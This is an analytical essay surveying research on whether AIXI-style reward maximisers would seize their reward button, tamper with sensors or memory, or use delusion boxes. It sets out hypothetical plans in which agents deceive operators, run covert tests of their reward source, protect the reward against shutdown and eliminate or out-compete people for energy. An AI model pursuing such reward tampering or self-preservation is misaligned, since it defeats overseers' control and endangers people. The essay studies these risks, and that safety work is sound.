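### What Hutter and Dewey said

Hutter raised much of this in his 2005 book on AIXI, and his 2007 article contains the same passage. He warns about agents that manipulate or threaten their teachers, but says the problem is not specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. He calls it "a general sociological problem" that successful AI will cause.

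Hutter was less worried about an agent that has no humans to manipulate and whose reward serves its own survival. In that case, AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback, but he expected it to resist because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

This reply is right about careless plans. Suppose a robot with 100 steps left could set its reward to 1 on every step, but would then forget to recharge and run out of power after 20 steps. Hacking would earn 20 in total and doing its task would earn 60, so AIXI would leave its reward alone. But AIXI also considers the plan of hacking the reward and continuing to recharge. If recharging takes every fifth step and earns nothing, this plan earns about 80. Hard drugs are bad for people partly because they damage the judgement and health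 people need to look after themselves. A false reward signal needn't do this to AIXI, which chooses its actions by the same formula before and after the hack.

In 2012, Hutter returned to the subject and imagined releasing a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain into society. He listed questions about how it would behave and gave provisional answers to several. On whether it would take drugs, in the sense of hacking its reward system, he answered "Likely no", because death would make its long-term reward small, though he also pointed readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau on agents that can interfere with their own inputs. He thought it would likely improve itself. He offered no similar reassurance about whether it would manipulate its teacher, and he left open whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths, killers or friendly. Hutter thought that many of these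 questions were essentially unexplored, and that some needed rigorous investigation before anyone risked the experiment. He also thought mathematics could eventually settle them, because AIXI has an exact definition.

Daniel Dewey had made the criticism more generally in 2011, arguing that reinforcement learning used in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. That isn't a human goal, so very intelligent agents of this kind would often come into conflict with us. Designers may arrange for reward to arrive when human goals are met, but the agent has no reason to preserve the arrangement if it can get the reward some other way. Pressing the button more carefully would therefore not solve the problem. Dewey proposed instead to build agents that maximise a utility function, which they might have to learn.

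Hutter's later work is closer to Dewey's view. In 2016, he and Everitt wrote that reinforcement learning is not a good control mechanism for generally intelligent agents. He later wrote *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* with two colleagues. It states that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually turns to hijacking its reward, contrary to what the comparison with people who avoid hard drugs had suggested.

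### Would it just sit there?

One objection accepts that the agent would seize the button but denies that this matters much. Olds's rats pressed their pedal for a day and a night and then slept. An agent that can reward itself might likewise keep pressing its button and take no interest in anything else, which would make it useless but not dangerous.

Dewey replies that the agent would keep protecting its reward. AIXI maximises the total reward over all its remaining steps, and pressing the button now earns nothing at later steps. Power cuts, rust or programmers taking back the button could stop the reward. Suppose that the agent has 100 steps left, gets 1 at each step while it holds the button, and has a 1% chance of losing it for good before each step. If it does nothing to protect the button, its expected total is about 63. Suppose instead that it spends the first ten steps on locks and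 a spare battery, earning nothing, and that this reduces the risk to 0.1% for each later step. Its expected total is then about 78, even with the 1% risk at each of the first ten steps.

The same reasoning applies to further precautions, though each one gains less. The universal prior always includes some programs in which the reward is cut off, so the agent can never be completely sure of its supply. For AIXI, the only reason against a precaution is the reward it would give up or put at risk by taking it. A person would at some point decide that they had taken enough precautions, but nothing in AIXI's formula corresponds to being satisfied. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* likewise warns that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop.

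The objection is right about some agents. An agent with only a few steps left has little future reward to protect, so it might as well just press the button. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that a reward maximiser of today's kind may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. AIXI has a related weakness, since its definition places it outside the world it acts on. An agent that doesn't connect damage to its own circuits with the loss of future reward would protect its button poorly. Dewey's reply therefore applies only to agents that can make this connection and plan far ahead.

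Even an agent that would sit idle once it had the reward button might do a lot of damage while taking it, since the programmers would presumably try to stop it. And they would still have failed to build a machine that pursues what they value.

### Could it leave and harm nobody?

People discussing AIXI online have suggested a more peaceful outcome. Fighting humanity is risky, so the agent might instead put the button on a spaceship and leave Earth. Space has plenty of solar power, and few people would bother to chase the agent.

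This could be the best plan, but AIXI has no preference between harming people and sparing them, so its choice depends on the odds. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left, and leaving quietly gives it a 95% chance of keeping the button for all of them, for an expected 950 steps of reward. If it first disables everyone who could follow it, the chance rises to 97%. That adds about 20 expected steps of reward, so the more violent plan is better if it takes no more than 20 extra steps. But if attacking people would provoke them and lower the chance to 90%, leaving quietly is better.

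*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason to expect the worse case. An agent that wants to keep receiving the maximum reward has to consider whatever might interrupt that reward, and people who can switch the agent off or take back the button are an obvious threat. They could also build a second agent, which might want the same resources. The longer the agent's horizon, the more reward it can expect to gain from each small reduction in these risks.

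The four premises imply that the programmers will lose control of the reward if the agent succeeds, but not that anybody gets hurt. That conclusion also requires that people are a continuing threat to the agent's reward, and that the agent loses less reward by removing the threat than by living with it. Both are plausible for an agent that is far more powerful than people and has a very long horizon. They are much less plausible for one that is only slightly more capable than its programmers, or that can easily get out of their reach.

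### Putting the button inside the agent

If the problem is that the agent can reach the button, a designer might try building the button into the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a sealed black box that observes events and issues rewards. The box could itself be an intelligent agent that works out what rewards humans would want to give, and it could even defend itself by punishing any attempt to modify it.

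They argue that an agent that understands its situation will be motivated to take control anyway. Moving the button doesn't change the agent's goal of maximising the number it receives. That number now comes out of the box, so the most rewarding plan may be to open the box, bypass it or feed it false information. The box is still part of the environment that the agent's actions affect, even though it is inside the casing, just as a robot's sensors and motors are.

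Punishment makes a failed seizure worse for the agent. In the earlier example, failure led to a reward of 0 at every remaining step. Suppose the box instead gives −1 at each of those steps. Seizure is then worth p(n − 2) − (1 − p)(n − 2), and with 100 steps left the break-even probability rises from about 0.61 to 0.81. This would deter a robot with a 70% chance of success but not one with a 90% chance. Heavier punishments would raise the break-even probability further, but the agent would still look for a way to take control of its reward, and its chances improve as it becomes more capable. The punishment also has to reach the agent through the same channel that the agent is trying to capture.

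The design therefore depends on the box remaining more capable than the agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers a similar arrangement, in which one agent checks the rewards another is trying to earn, and says the checker would have to be the more powerful of the two, in a somewhat subtle sense. If designers could build a checker that was more powerful than the agent and reliably judged as people would, they would already have solved much of the problem the button was supposed to solve.

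Demski and Garrabrant call the missing property robustness to relative scale. A design has it if it doesn't rely on its parts being similarly powerful. They illustrate the danger with an agent made of two subsystems, one that tries to form accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second becomes too capable relative to the first, it may do better by fooling the first than by changing the world. An agent may fool its reward box in the same way.

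The agent could use the box to evaluate plans in advance instead of waiting for its output. It would predict where each plan leads and have the box, as it is now, score the predicted outcome. The intact box would also score any plan to break it open, and there is no reason for that score to be high. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser is based on this idea, and it no longer maximises reward.

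## Can the agent learn that the task matters and not the button?

The reward button argument assumes the agent learns that pressing the button causes reward. But careful programmers press the button only when the robot has done what they want, so its experience fits equally well with the belief that doing the task causes reward. A robot that never gave up this belief would have no reason to seize the button and would keep clearing cans.

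### Two programs that fit the same history

Suppose AIXI controls the can-collecting robot and only two programs are left. The task program predicts a reward of 1 whenever the robot clears an empty can, and the button program predicts the same reward whenever the button is pressed. They agree about everything else, including what the robot's camera will show. For 5,000 steps, the programmers press the button each time the robot clears an empty can and at no other time. Both programs predict every reward correctly, so the ratio between their weights doesn't change.

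The universal prior sets that starting ratio. If the task program is 3 bits shorter, it has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the button program, or 8/9 against 1/9 when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. The weights are reversed if the button program is 3 bits shorter. Another 5,000 steps of the same kind would not change the ratio, and a more intelligent agent would do no better, because the data fit both programs equally well.

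At step 5,001, a programmer puts a coffee mug on the button while the robot is idle, and the reward is 1. The task program predicted 0, so its weight falls to 0 and the button program's weight rises from 1/9 to 1.

The full version of AIXI would also have a patched task program, which predicts a reward for each cleared can and one extra reward at step 5,001. This program fits the whole history. But writing down a number as large as 5,001 takes about 13 bits, so the patched program is 10 bits longer than the button program and has about a thousandth of its weight. Each further accident adds roughly another 13 bits, while the button program stays the same length.

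### Why no observation favours the task

An accident of some other kind might seem able to favour the task program, but there are only four possible cases:

| Robot clears a can | Button goes down | Task program predicts | Button program predicts | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The button program is correct in every row, because all reward arrives through the button. By Bayes' rule, each new reward multiplies the odds in favour of the task program by the probability that program gave to the reward, divided by the probability the button program gave to it. The button program always gave a probability of 1, so this ratio is at most 1 and the odds in favour of the task program can never rise.

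Explaining the situation to the robot doesn't help either. A programmer might truthfully tell it that people care about the cans and that the button is only a signal. But this explanation is consistent with a world in which reward follows the button, so AIXI could believe it and still expect reward only from button presses.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the point in general terms. People send an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

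Observations can refute the button program, but only in favour of a cause even closer to the agent. If the cable short-circuits and reward arrives without a press, the robot learns that reward follows the current in the cable. Other possible causes lie between the task and the button. In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an observer presses a button when they see an apricot on a plate. This works as long as the button is pressed exactly when an apricot is there. If a convincing wax apricot also led to a press, the agent would learn that the observer only has to believe the apricot is real.

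### Does the truth win in the end?

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) apply this reasoning to AIXI in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They note that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". Because this hypothesis is true, they expect it to "likely come to dominate" AIXI's beliefs. If AIXI could then take over the world and set its reward to the maximum, it would find and carry out a plan to do so.

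The word "likely" is needed because being true isn't enough for a hypothesis to dominate. AIXI never rules out a false program that fits its experience equally well. To tell the key from the task, it needs to see a step where the key pressed doesn't match how well the task was done. With human operators, this would probably happen fairly soon, since people press the wrong key or forget to press one. If they make such a mistake once in a thousand steps on average, the chance of 5,000 steps without one is less than 1%.

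### The box, the camera and the piece of paper

An agent could also create the evidence that distinguishes the task from the button itself. The 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues bases its argument on this possibility, and Cohen and Hutter explain it for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. Nobody can write down a complete model of the real world, so the agent has to learn how its actions affect the number. The number is assumed to be a perfect measure, which removes the usual worry that the designers have chosen a poor one, but it still has to reach the agent through some physical device.

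The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. An agent convinced that reward depends on the box would try to make the world better, while one that thought reward depends on the camera would only need to control what the camera sees.

The agent can test which is correct by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the box hypothesis. From then on, it maximises the number the camera records.

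In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument. In simplified form, they are:

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information when the information is worth the cost.
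3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis and against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If its range of actions is wide enough, some course of action would probably give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment, and 5 and 6 lead from there to a takeover. Cohen supports the first assumption with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its early attempts at each game to work out what brings reward. He doesn't think the second assumption has to be true, and says he has designed an agent that violates it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

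### Would the agent run the experiment?

Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI may explore because it cares about future reward. The can-collecting robot's equivalent of the paper experiment is to press the button once without clearing a can.

Suppose the task program has a weight of 8/9 and the button program 1/9, and honest work earns an average of 0.6 a step. If the task program is correct, the robot earns nothing on the step it uses for the test and then goes back to work. If the button program is correct, it earns 1 on that step and can keep pressing for the rest of its life. With n steps left, its options are worth:

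honest work = 0.6n

test first = 8/9 × 0.6(n − 1) + 1/9 × n

Honest work and testing first are worth the same when n is 12. With 100 steps left, honest work is worth 60 and testing first is worth about 63.9, so the robot runs the test even though it thinks the button program is probably wrong. For other odds, the break-even n is 1.5 times the odds in favour of the task. But Cohen gives the extreme case of an agent that shouldn't test its two hypotheses, because it cares only about its next five rewards and thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other.

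This calculation leaves out how the programmers would react. If a robot pressed its own button in front of them, they might stop it from using what it learned. Cohen still expects a brilliant agent to find an experiment that risks little, and some of these wouldn't look like experiments. For example, the robot could leave a can where a programmer is likely to miss it and see whether clearing it brings a reward.

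### Could a prior favour the task?

If the agent started with a strong enough bias towards the task, it would never run the test. Suppose the task program is 40 bits shorter than the button program, making it about a trillion times more likely. The test is then worthwhile only if the agent has more than about 1.6 trillion steps left, or 52,000 years at one step a second.

Accidental presses would still reduce this bias. At 13 bits for each patch, the task program would be 27 bits shorter than the button program after one accident, 14 after two and 1 after three. After the fourth, it would be 12 bits longer and have about 1/4,000 of the button program's weight. The robot might run the test sooner, because after the second accident it would already be worthwhile if more than about 25,000 steps remained.

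The size of the bias depends on what the agent has to model. Cohen accepts that his third assumption would probably fail for an agent that only plays chess. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is far simpler than one that includes Earth, a computer that simulates chess games, and the place where that computer records who won. Such an agent would also have trouble thinking of an experiment, since it can only move pieces.

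A robot that works in an office already has to model cables, cameras and people, so a rule that ties reward to one particular button takes few extra bits. A program that predicts reward from the task alone might even be longer, because it would need to define everything the programmers value, and they chose a button because they couldn't write that definition. A program that already simulates the programmers could predict reward from their approval instead, but every stray press would be evidence against it.

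The interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that designers could strengthen the bias by covering the camera with paper during training and telling the agent that the rewards it receives at those times don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a signal to tell it this, such as a second button. The camera hypothesis would then become "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the second button", which fits all the data and is only slightly longer. Repeating the trick in different ways might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignored it, and Cohen said he would like people to investigate whether this is reasonable.

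He has also argued that a bias like this would make an agent less capable, because an agent that dismisses one reasonable hypothesis without evidence probably dismisses others too. This is plausible for a bias that arises by chance in training, but designers might be able to limit one to a single belief. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show that AIXI can remain just as competent in most respects while believing, for instance, that touching the button would end all reward. AIXI would never test this belief, and seeing other people press the button wouldn't refute it. But the designers would have to specify in advance every action that counts as touching the button, including persuading somebody else to press it.

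### From tampering to competition for energy

A piece of paper in front of a camera is harmless in itself, but the agent would keep protecting its reward, just as it would with the button. The Conversation explains that more energy could always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans, so the agent would compete with people for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". People need some of that energy to grow food, and they would have none left if the agent could gain this much power and beat them in a direct contest.

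This argument needs people only to use energy, and the agent doesn't have to see them as a threat. It does require the agent to care about extremely small improvements. In Cohen's example, an agent raises its probability of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The increase is less than one in a million, but over a million years it is worth 0.9 years of maximal reward. A further tenfold reduction in the risk would add about 33 days. For an agent with a horizon of one hour, the first improvement would be worth about three thousandths of a second.

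Cohen's interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't simply change its own code to set the reward to the maximum, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. He answered that people would notice and switch it off, so the high reward would be brief unless the agent also stopped them from intervening. He added that an agent almost certain of maximal reward would be wary of doing anything unprecedented, such as taking its own computer apart. The same caution might protect people for a while if taking their energy would endanger the reward more than the extra defences would protect it, but it wouldn't protect them from an agent that could take the energy safely.

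The interviewers also asked whether other advanced agents could restrain this one. Cohen thinks that guards built the same way would also want control of their own rewards. The most capable agent could offer them all maximal reward for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. He is assuming that the guards are also long-term reward maximisers and believe the offer.

### Is reward the goal or only something to predict?

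Another criticism is that the argument confuses what an agent predicts with what it wants. In an online exchange with Cohen, one critic imagined a monk who correctly expects narcotics to feel more rewarding than meditation. He still refuses them because he knows they would change his goals. An advanced agent might likewise understand exactly where its reward comes from without pursuing it.

Cohen answered that it makes no difference why an agent pursues reward. An agent that plays unfamiliar video games must treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, and then pursue success. It is deliberately maximising reward, whether it does so because it loves games or for some other reason. He compared this to predicting that Edward Snowden would probably be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, which one can do without knowing why Snowden would go there.

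The critic replied that competent agents use what they observe to find better means to their goals, without changing the goals. Another commenter pointed out that somebody who enjoys a video game doesn't want a high score from cheating. The player and the reward maximiser would therefore behave differently once cheating became possible.

In the interview, Cohen says that part of the disagreement is verbal. He says that an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess, others say that it just wants to win at chess, and he thinks both describe the same thing. This is true as long as winning and reward coincide. But if agents learn that a piece of paper also produces reward, one that wants reward will use the paper, while one that wants to win will keep playing. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses this kind of choice to define a "reward optimizer" as an agent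 that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

AIXI is a reward optimiser in this sense. Its formula adds up rewards, and its programs only predict which actions will bring them, so evidence about the button can change its plans but not its goal. The monk is therefore no objection to the argument about AIXI. The question remains open for a trained system. High scores in training can't settle it, because a system that pursues reward and one that pursues winning would have earned the same scores if cheating was impossible.

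## Sensors, delusion boxes and an agent that stands outside its world

Cohen's piece of paper interferes with the reward between the display and the camera. In a real machine, a reward goes through several stages between a person's judgement and the calculation that picks the next action. AIXI's mathematics can describe tampering at some of these stages but not at others.

### Five places to interfere

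Suppose the can-collecting robot clears an empty can. A programmer sees this, approves and presses the button. A signal travels down a cable, the robot's computer stores a 1 in its memory, and the program that chooses actions reads it. The robot could interfere at any stage:

| Place | How the robot could interfere | Can AIXI's hypotheses describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The person who judges | Hide a can instead of clearing it | Yes |
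| The button | Wedge something against it | Yes |
| The wire or sensor | Connect a battery to the cable | Yes |
| The stored record | Overwrite the number in memory | Only until the agent receives the reward |
| The agent's own program | Replace the rule that chooses actions | No |

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a program can simulate a person, a button or a cable in the same way as it simulates an office. (The agent might also change what the person wants, which matters most for designs that learn people's values.)

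If a computer stores the reward in a file before passing it to AIXI, that file is part of the environment. Once AIXI receives the reward, it becomes part of the history in Hutter's formula. The formula treats this history as fixed and exactly known, so AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own record is wrong. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it.

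The agent's own program doesn't appear in the hypotheses. The formula assumes that the same rule will choose the action at every later step.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) replaces these physical details with one imaginary device, the delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The delusion box made it possible to compare agents with different aims.

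They divide the world into the box and an inner environment, which contains everything else. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action together with a short program, d. The inner environment responds to the action with an observation, the box runs d on that observation, and the agent receives the result:

what the agent receives = d(what the inner environment sends)

At the start, d changes nothing. But the observation includes the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, so the agent can send the program "leave the camera image alone and set the reward to 1".

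The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects per step if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is then worth at least P × 1 per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

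P > 1/(2 − r̄)

This threshold is about 0.71 for a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work, and about 0.95 for one that gets 0.95. If honest work always gave a reward of 1, the threshold would be 1 and the agent would gain nothing from the box or from seizing the button.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, remarks that these arguments are "not complete proofs", although Ring and Orseau write them formally. Ring and Orseau mostly call their results "statements" and "arguments". One gap is that they assume the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs. Hibbard explains that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1, but AIXI might stop exploring before P is high enough, and an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never try the box. Hibbard also points out that the arguments don't rely on the universal prior, so they apply to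 reward-seeking agents that assign probabilities in other ways.

### Agents that don't seek reward

Ring and Orseau consider three agents that pursue something other than reward and conclude that two of them would use the delusion box. This suggests that reward is not the only source of the problem.

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose the goal is to see a tidy office. Tidying takes 10 steps, while the delusion box could show a picture of a tidy office after 1. If the agent gives probability P to the box working, using the box is worth P × ½ and tidying is worth (½)¹⁰, so the agent will use the box when P is above 1/512. The agent does this even though it receives no reward signal, because its goal is defined by what it observes and the box can produce that observation sooner.

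The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. An office full of people is hard to predict, so the agent programs the delusion box to show it the same input at every step.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It looks for inputs it thought improbable, because these eliminate the most hypotheses. It learns nothing about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it would not consistently use the delusion box. They suggest such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

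This conclusion depends on the box being unable to produce randomness, because a box that could would supply an endless stream of improbable inputs. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the knowledge-seeker may prefer real observations if the box's programs can't generate all observations with equal probability.

In an experiment close to this case, Aslanides (2016, *AIXIJS*) put several knowledge-seeking agents in a small maze with a tile that produced random inputs. Two of them valued improbable inputs, and one of these used essentially the same utility function as Ring and Orseau's agent. Both got stuck on the noise and didn't explore the maze. Another agent valued changes in its own beliefs, and it explored normally because it learned nothing from the noise. A knowledge-seeker's resistance to the delusion box may therefore depend on how its designers measure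 knowledge. Hibbard also objects that a knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialised, while people will want agents for many purposes. He proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead.

The agents that use the box differ in what they can still see. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a human drug user, but note that it can still reason and receive information. It only has to falsify its reward signal and can leave the camera image intact, so it could still see people coming to take the box away. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the image, so they blind themselves.

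### A blue tile in a gridworld

Aslanides's maze was part of AIXIjs, a browser program he wrote for a master's thesis supervised by Leike and Hutter. The program runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes the usual set-up. The agent moves around a grid of tiles and senses only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. A hidden dispenser gives 100 points with a fixed probability, usually 0.75, at each step the agent spends on it. A good agent updates its beliefs as it searches for the dispenser, and stays on the dispenser once it finds it.

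To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a blue tile to a similar grid. An agent that steps on it can modify its sensors so that every later reward is the largest number feasible in the programming language, about 10¹⁶.

At first the agent explored normally, looking for the dispenser. It could plan only six steps ahead, and as soon as the blue tile came within that distance, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile. Afterwards it had no incentive to do anything useful, because every action now brought the same enormous reward.

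The agent had never stood on the blue tile, so it could not have learned from experience what the tile did. In the standard version of AIXIjs, the agent knows the maze's layout and how the maze works from the start, and only has to learn where the dispenser is. The demonstration therefore leaves out a large part of the argument about the reward button, in which an agent learns for itself that its reward comes through a device it can control.

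The choice was also very one-sided, since six steps at the dispenser could earn at most 600 points and a single step after the modification earned more than ten trillion times as much. Nobody in the maze could resist the agent or switch it off. Any working reward maximiser that knew these facts would have headed for the tile, and Aslanides writes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational thing for such an agent to do. The demonstration illustrates the reward button argument with a running program, but it doesn't test whether the argument's premises are true of real systems. The agent's later idleness isn't evidence against Dewey's prediction of endless precautions, because nothing in the maze threatened the reward.

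### More places inside the agent

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, looked more closely at the agent's internal parts. They imagine a designer who builds a reward function into an agent, along with sensors and a procedure for forming beliefs. They identify six things the agent could corrupt, shown here for a robot that gets reward for a tidy room:

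| What the agent corrupts | Example | When this raises its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Write the maximum reward into memory | In all the designs they consider |
| Reward function | Change the rule so that every room scores the maximum | Whenever the agent has a built-in reward function |
| Observations | Replace the camera feed with pictures of a tidy room | When reward depends on observations |
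| Observation function | Reprogram the camera to show every room as tidy | When reward depends on observations |
| Beliefs | Edit the stored belief that the room is dirty | When reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update | Make the robot interpret all evidence as a sign of tidiness | When reward depends on beliefs |

An agent has a reason to corrupt something only if its reward depends on that thing. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can do well by closing its eyes. This doesn't help if the robot is rewarded for believing there is no mess, because it still believes the mess is there, but it may then gain by editing the belief. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates perfectly by Bayes' rule would have any opportunity or incentive to do this.

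They adapted AIXIjs to demonstrate the first four kinds of corruption, on grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 tiles. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took it. These agents also knew everything about the grid except where the dispenser was, so the experiments have the same limitation as the original.

Majha and colleagues classify AIXI itself as fully dualistic, meaning it can't influence its observations, rewards or beliefs. This is right about beliefs but misleading about rewards. In Hutter's formula, the program that simulates the room also outputs the reward, so AIXI's actions can affect the reward through anything in the room. Majha and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a sufficiently intelligent approximation of AIXI would modify its reward signal.

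### A player outside the game

AIXI doesn't know that it is a machine in the world, so some critics might doubt that it could tamper with anything. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Similarly, nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy. The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* traces this separation to computability. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so it can't be part of any environment it considers.

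However, AIXI can seize a reward button without knowing about itself. Someone playing a video game can make their character press a button without believing that they live inside the game. AIXI needs only a program which predicts that a certain command closes the robot's gripper, and that closing the gripper on the button brings a reward of 1. The program doesn't have to model what computes the command. AIXI could plan to cut a cable, cover a camera or deceive a person in the same way. The objection therefore doesn't affect the reward button argument as long as the plan involves only things outside the agent.

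It does matter when a plan changes the agent. Suppose the robot has 100 steps left and earns 0.6 a step by honest work. A lever in the office gives it a single reward of 1, but also replaces its program with one that makes it stand still forever. AIXI's formula assumes that it will go on choosing the best action at every later step, so if its hypotheses predict no other effect, it compares:

- work: 0.6 × 100 = 60
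- pull the lever, then work: 1 + 0.6 × 99 = 60.4

It pulls the lever and earns 1 in total instead of 60.

AIXI could avoid this mistake if it had evidence about the lever. Some of its programs predict that after the lever moves, the robot's limbs stop responding to commands and the reward stays at 0. If these programs have more than about 0.7% of the weight, AIXI leaves the lever alone. Watching the lever disable other robots might give them that much weight. But AIXI would think of the change as paralysis, because its hypotheses describe only how the environment responds to its commands. It cannot represent a lever that leaves its limbs working but changes what it is trying to do. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent embedded in the world must think of itself as one more physical system, with parts that can be modified and can work against each other.

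Ring and Orseau take a step in this direction by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. The agent sees a copy of its current code among its inputs, though an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs it. In their simplest case, the code either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that makes the delusion box set the reward to 0. With its original code, the agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, so maximising reward is the same task as preserving the code.

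Ring and Orseau conclude that a reward-seeker in this position behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, but they expect that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way. This supports Dewey's view that an agent with a guaranteed source of reward would still have something to protect.

### Missing probability as death

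AIXI's definition does contain something like the agent's own death. The probabilities it assigns to its next input can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it uses for prediction stop printing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall at each step as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. Death here means that the agent receives no more inputs and so can take no more actions. They prove that a reward maximiser treats death exactly like entering a state where the reward is always 0 and which it can never leave.

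Because dying is worth 0 whatever scale of rewards the designers choose, adding the same number to every reward can change whether an agent prefers to stay alive, though it usually makes no difference to an agent's choices. Suppose the can-collecting robot has 100 steps left, earns 0.6 a step and could throw itself down an open stairwell. Staying alive is worth 60 and dying is worth 0, so it keeps away from the stairs. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −40 and dying is still worth 0, so the robot throws itself down the stairwell.

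Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, and all its experience comes from steps that it survived. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that differ only in the risk of death at each step, which is 1% in one and zero in the other. Each step it survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis by 0.99. After 100 steps, the weight of that hypothesis has fallen from 50% to about 27%, and after 500 steps it is below 1%. If the risky hypothesis is true, fewer than one agent in 150 survives 500 steps,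 but each survivor estimates its risk of death at the next step as about 1 in 15,000, when the true risk is 1 in 100.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In any computable environment, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance that it will die at the next step tends to zero for the actions it actually takes, whatever the true risk. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it, because if it never goes near the stairwell, it gets no evidence that falling is safe.

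This suggests that AIXI would protect its button better than its own computer. It can learn that the button's cable might fail, because its reward falls to 0 when that happens, but it can't learn from the permanent failure of its own computer, because it would observe nothing afterward. Only indirect evidence, such as watching similar computers break down, could make it more careful with its own.

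### Putting the agent into its own hypotheses

The most direct way to embed AIXI in its world is to have its hypotheses predict its actions as well as its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed this idea fails, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it, so they provided one.

In one example, the agent outputs 0 or 1 at each step and gets the same number back as its reward. A person would notice this rule almost at once, and ordinary AIXI learns it easily. But joint AIXI also judges each hypothesis by how well it predicts the agent's actions, so a hypothesis with the correct reward rule can lose weight because it predicts the actions badly.

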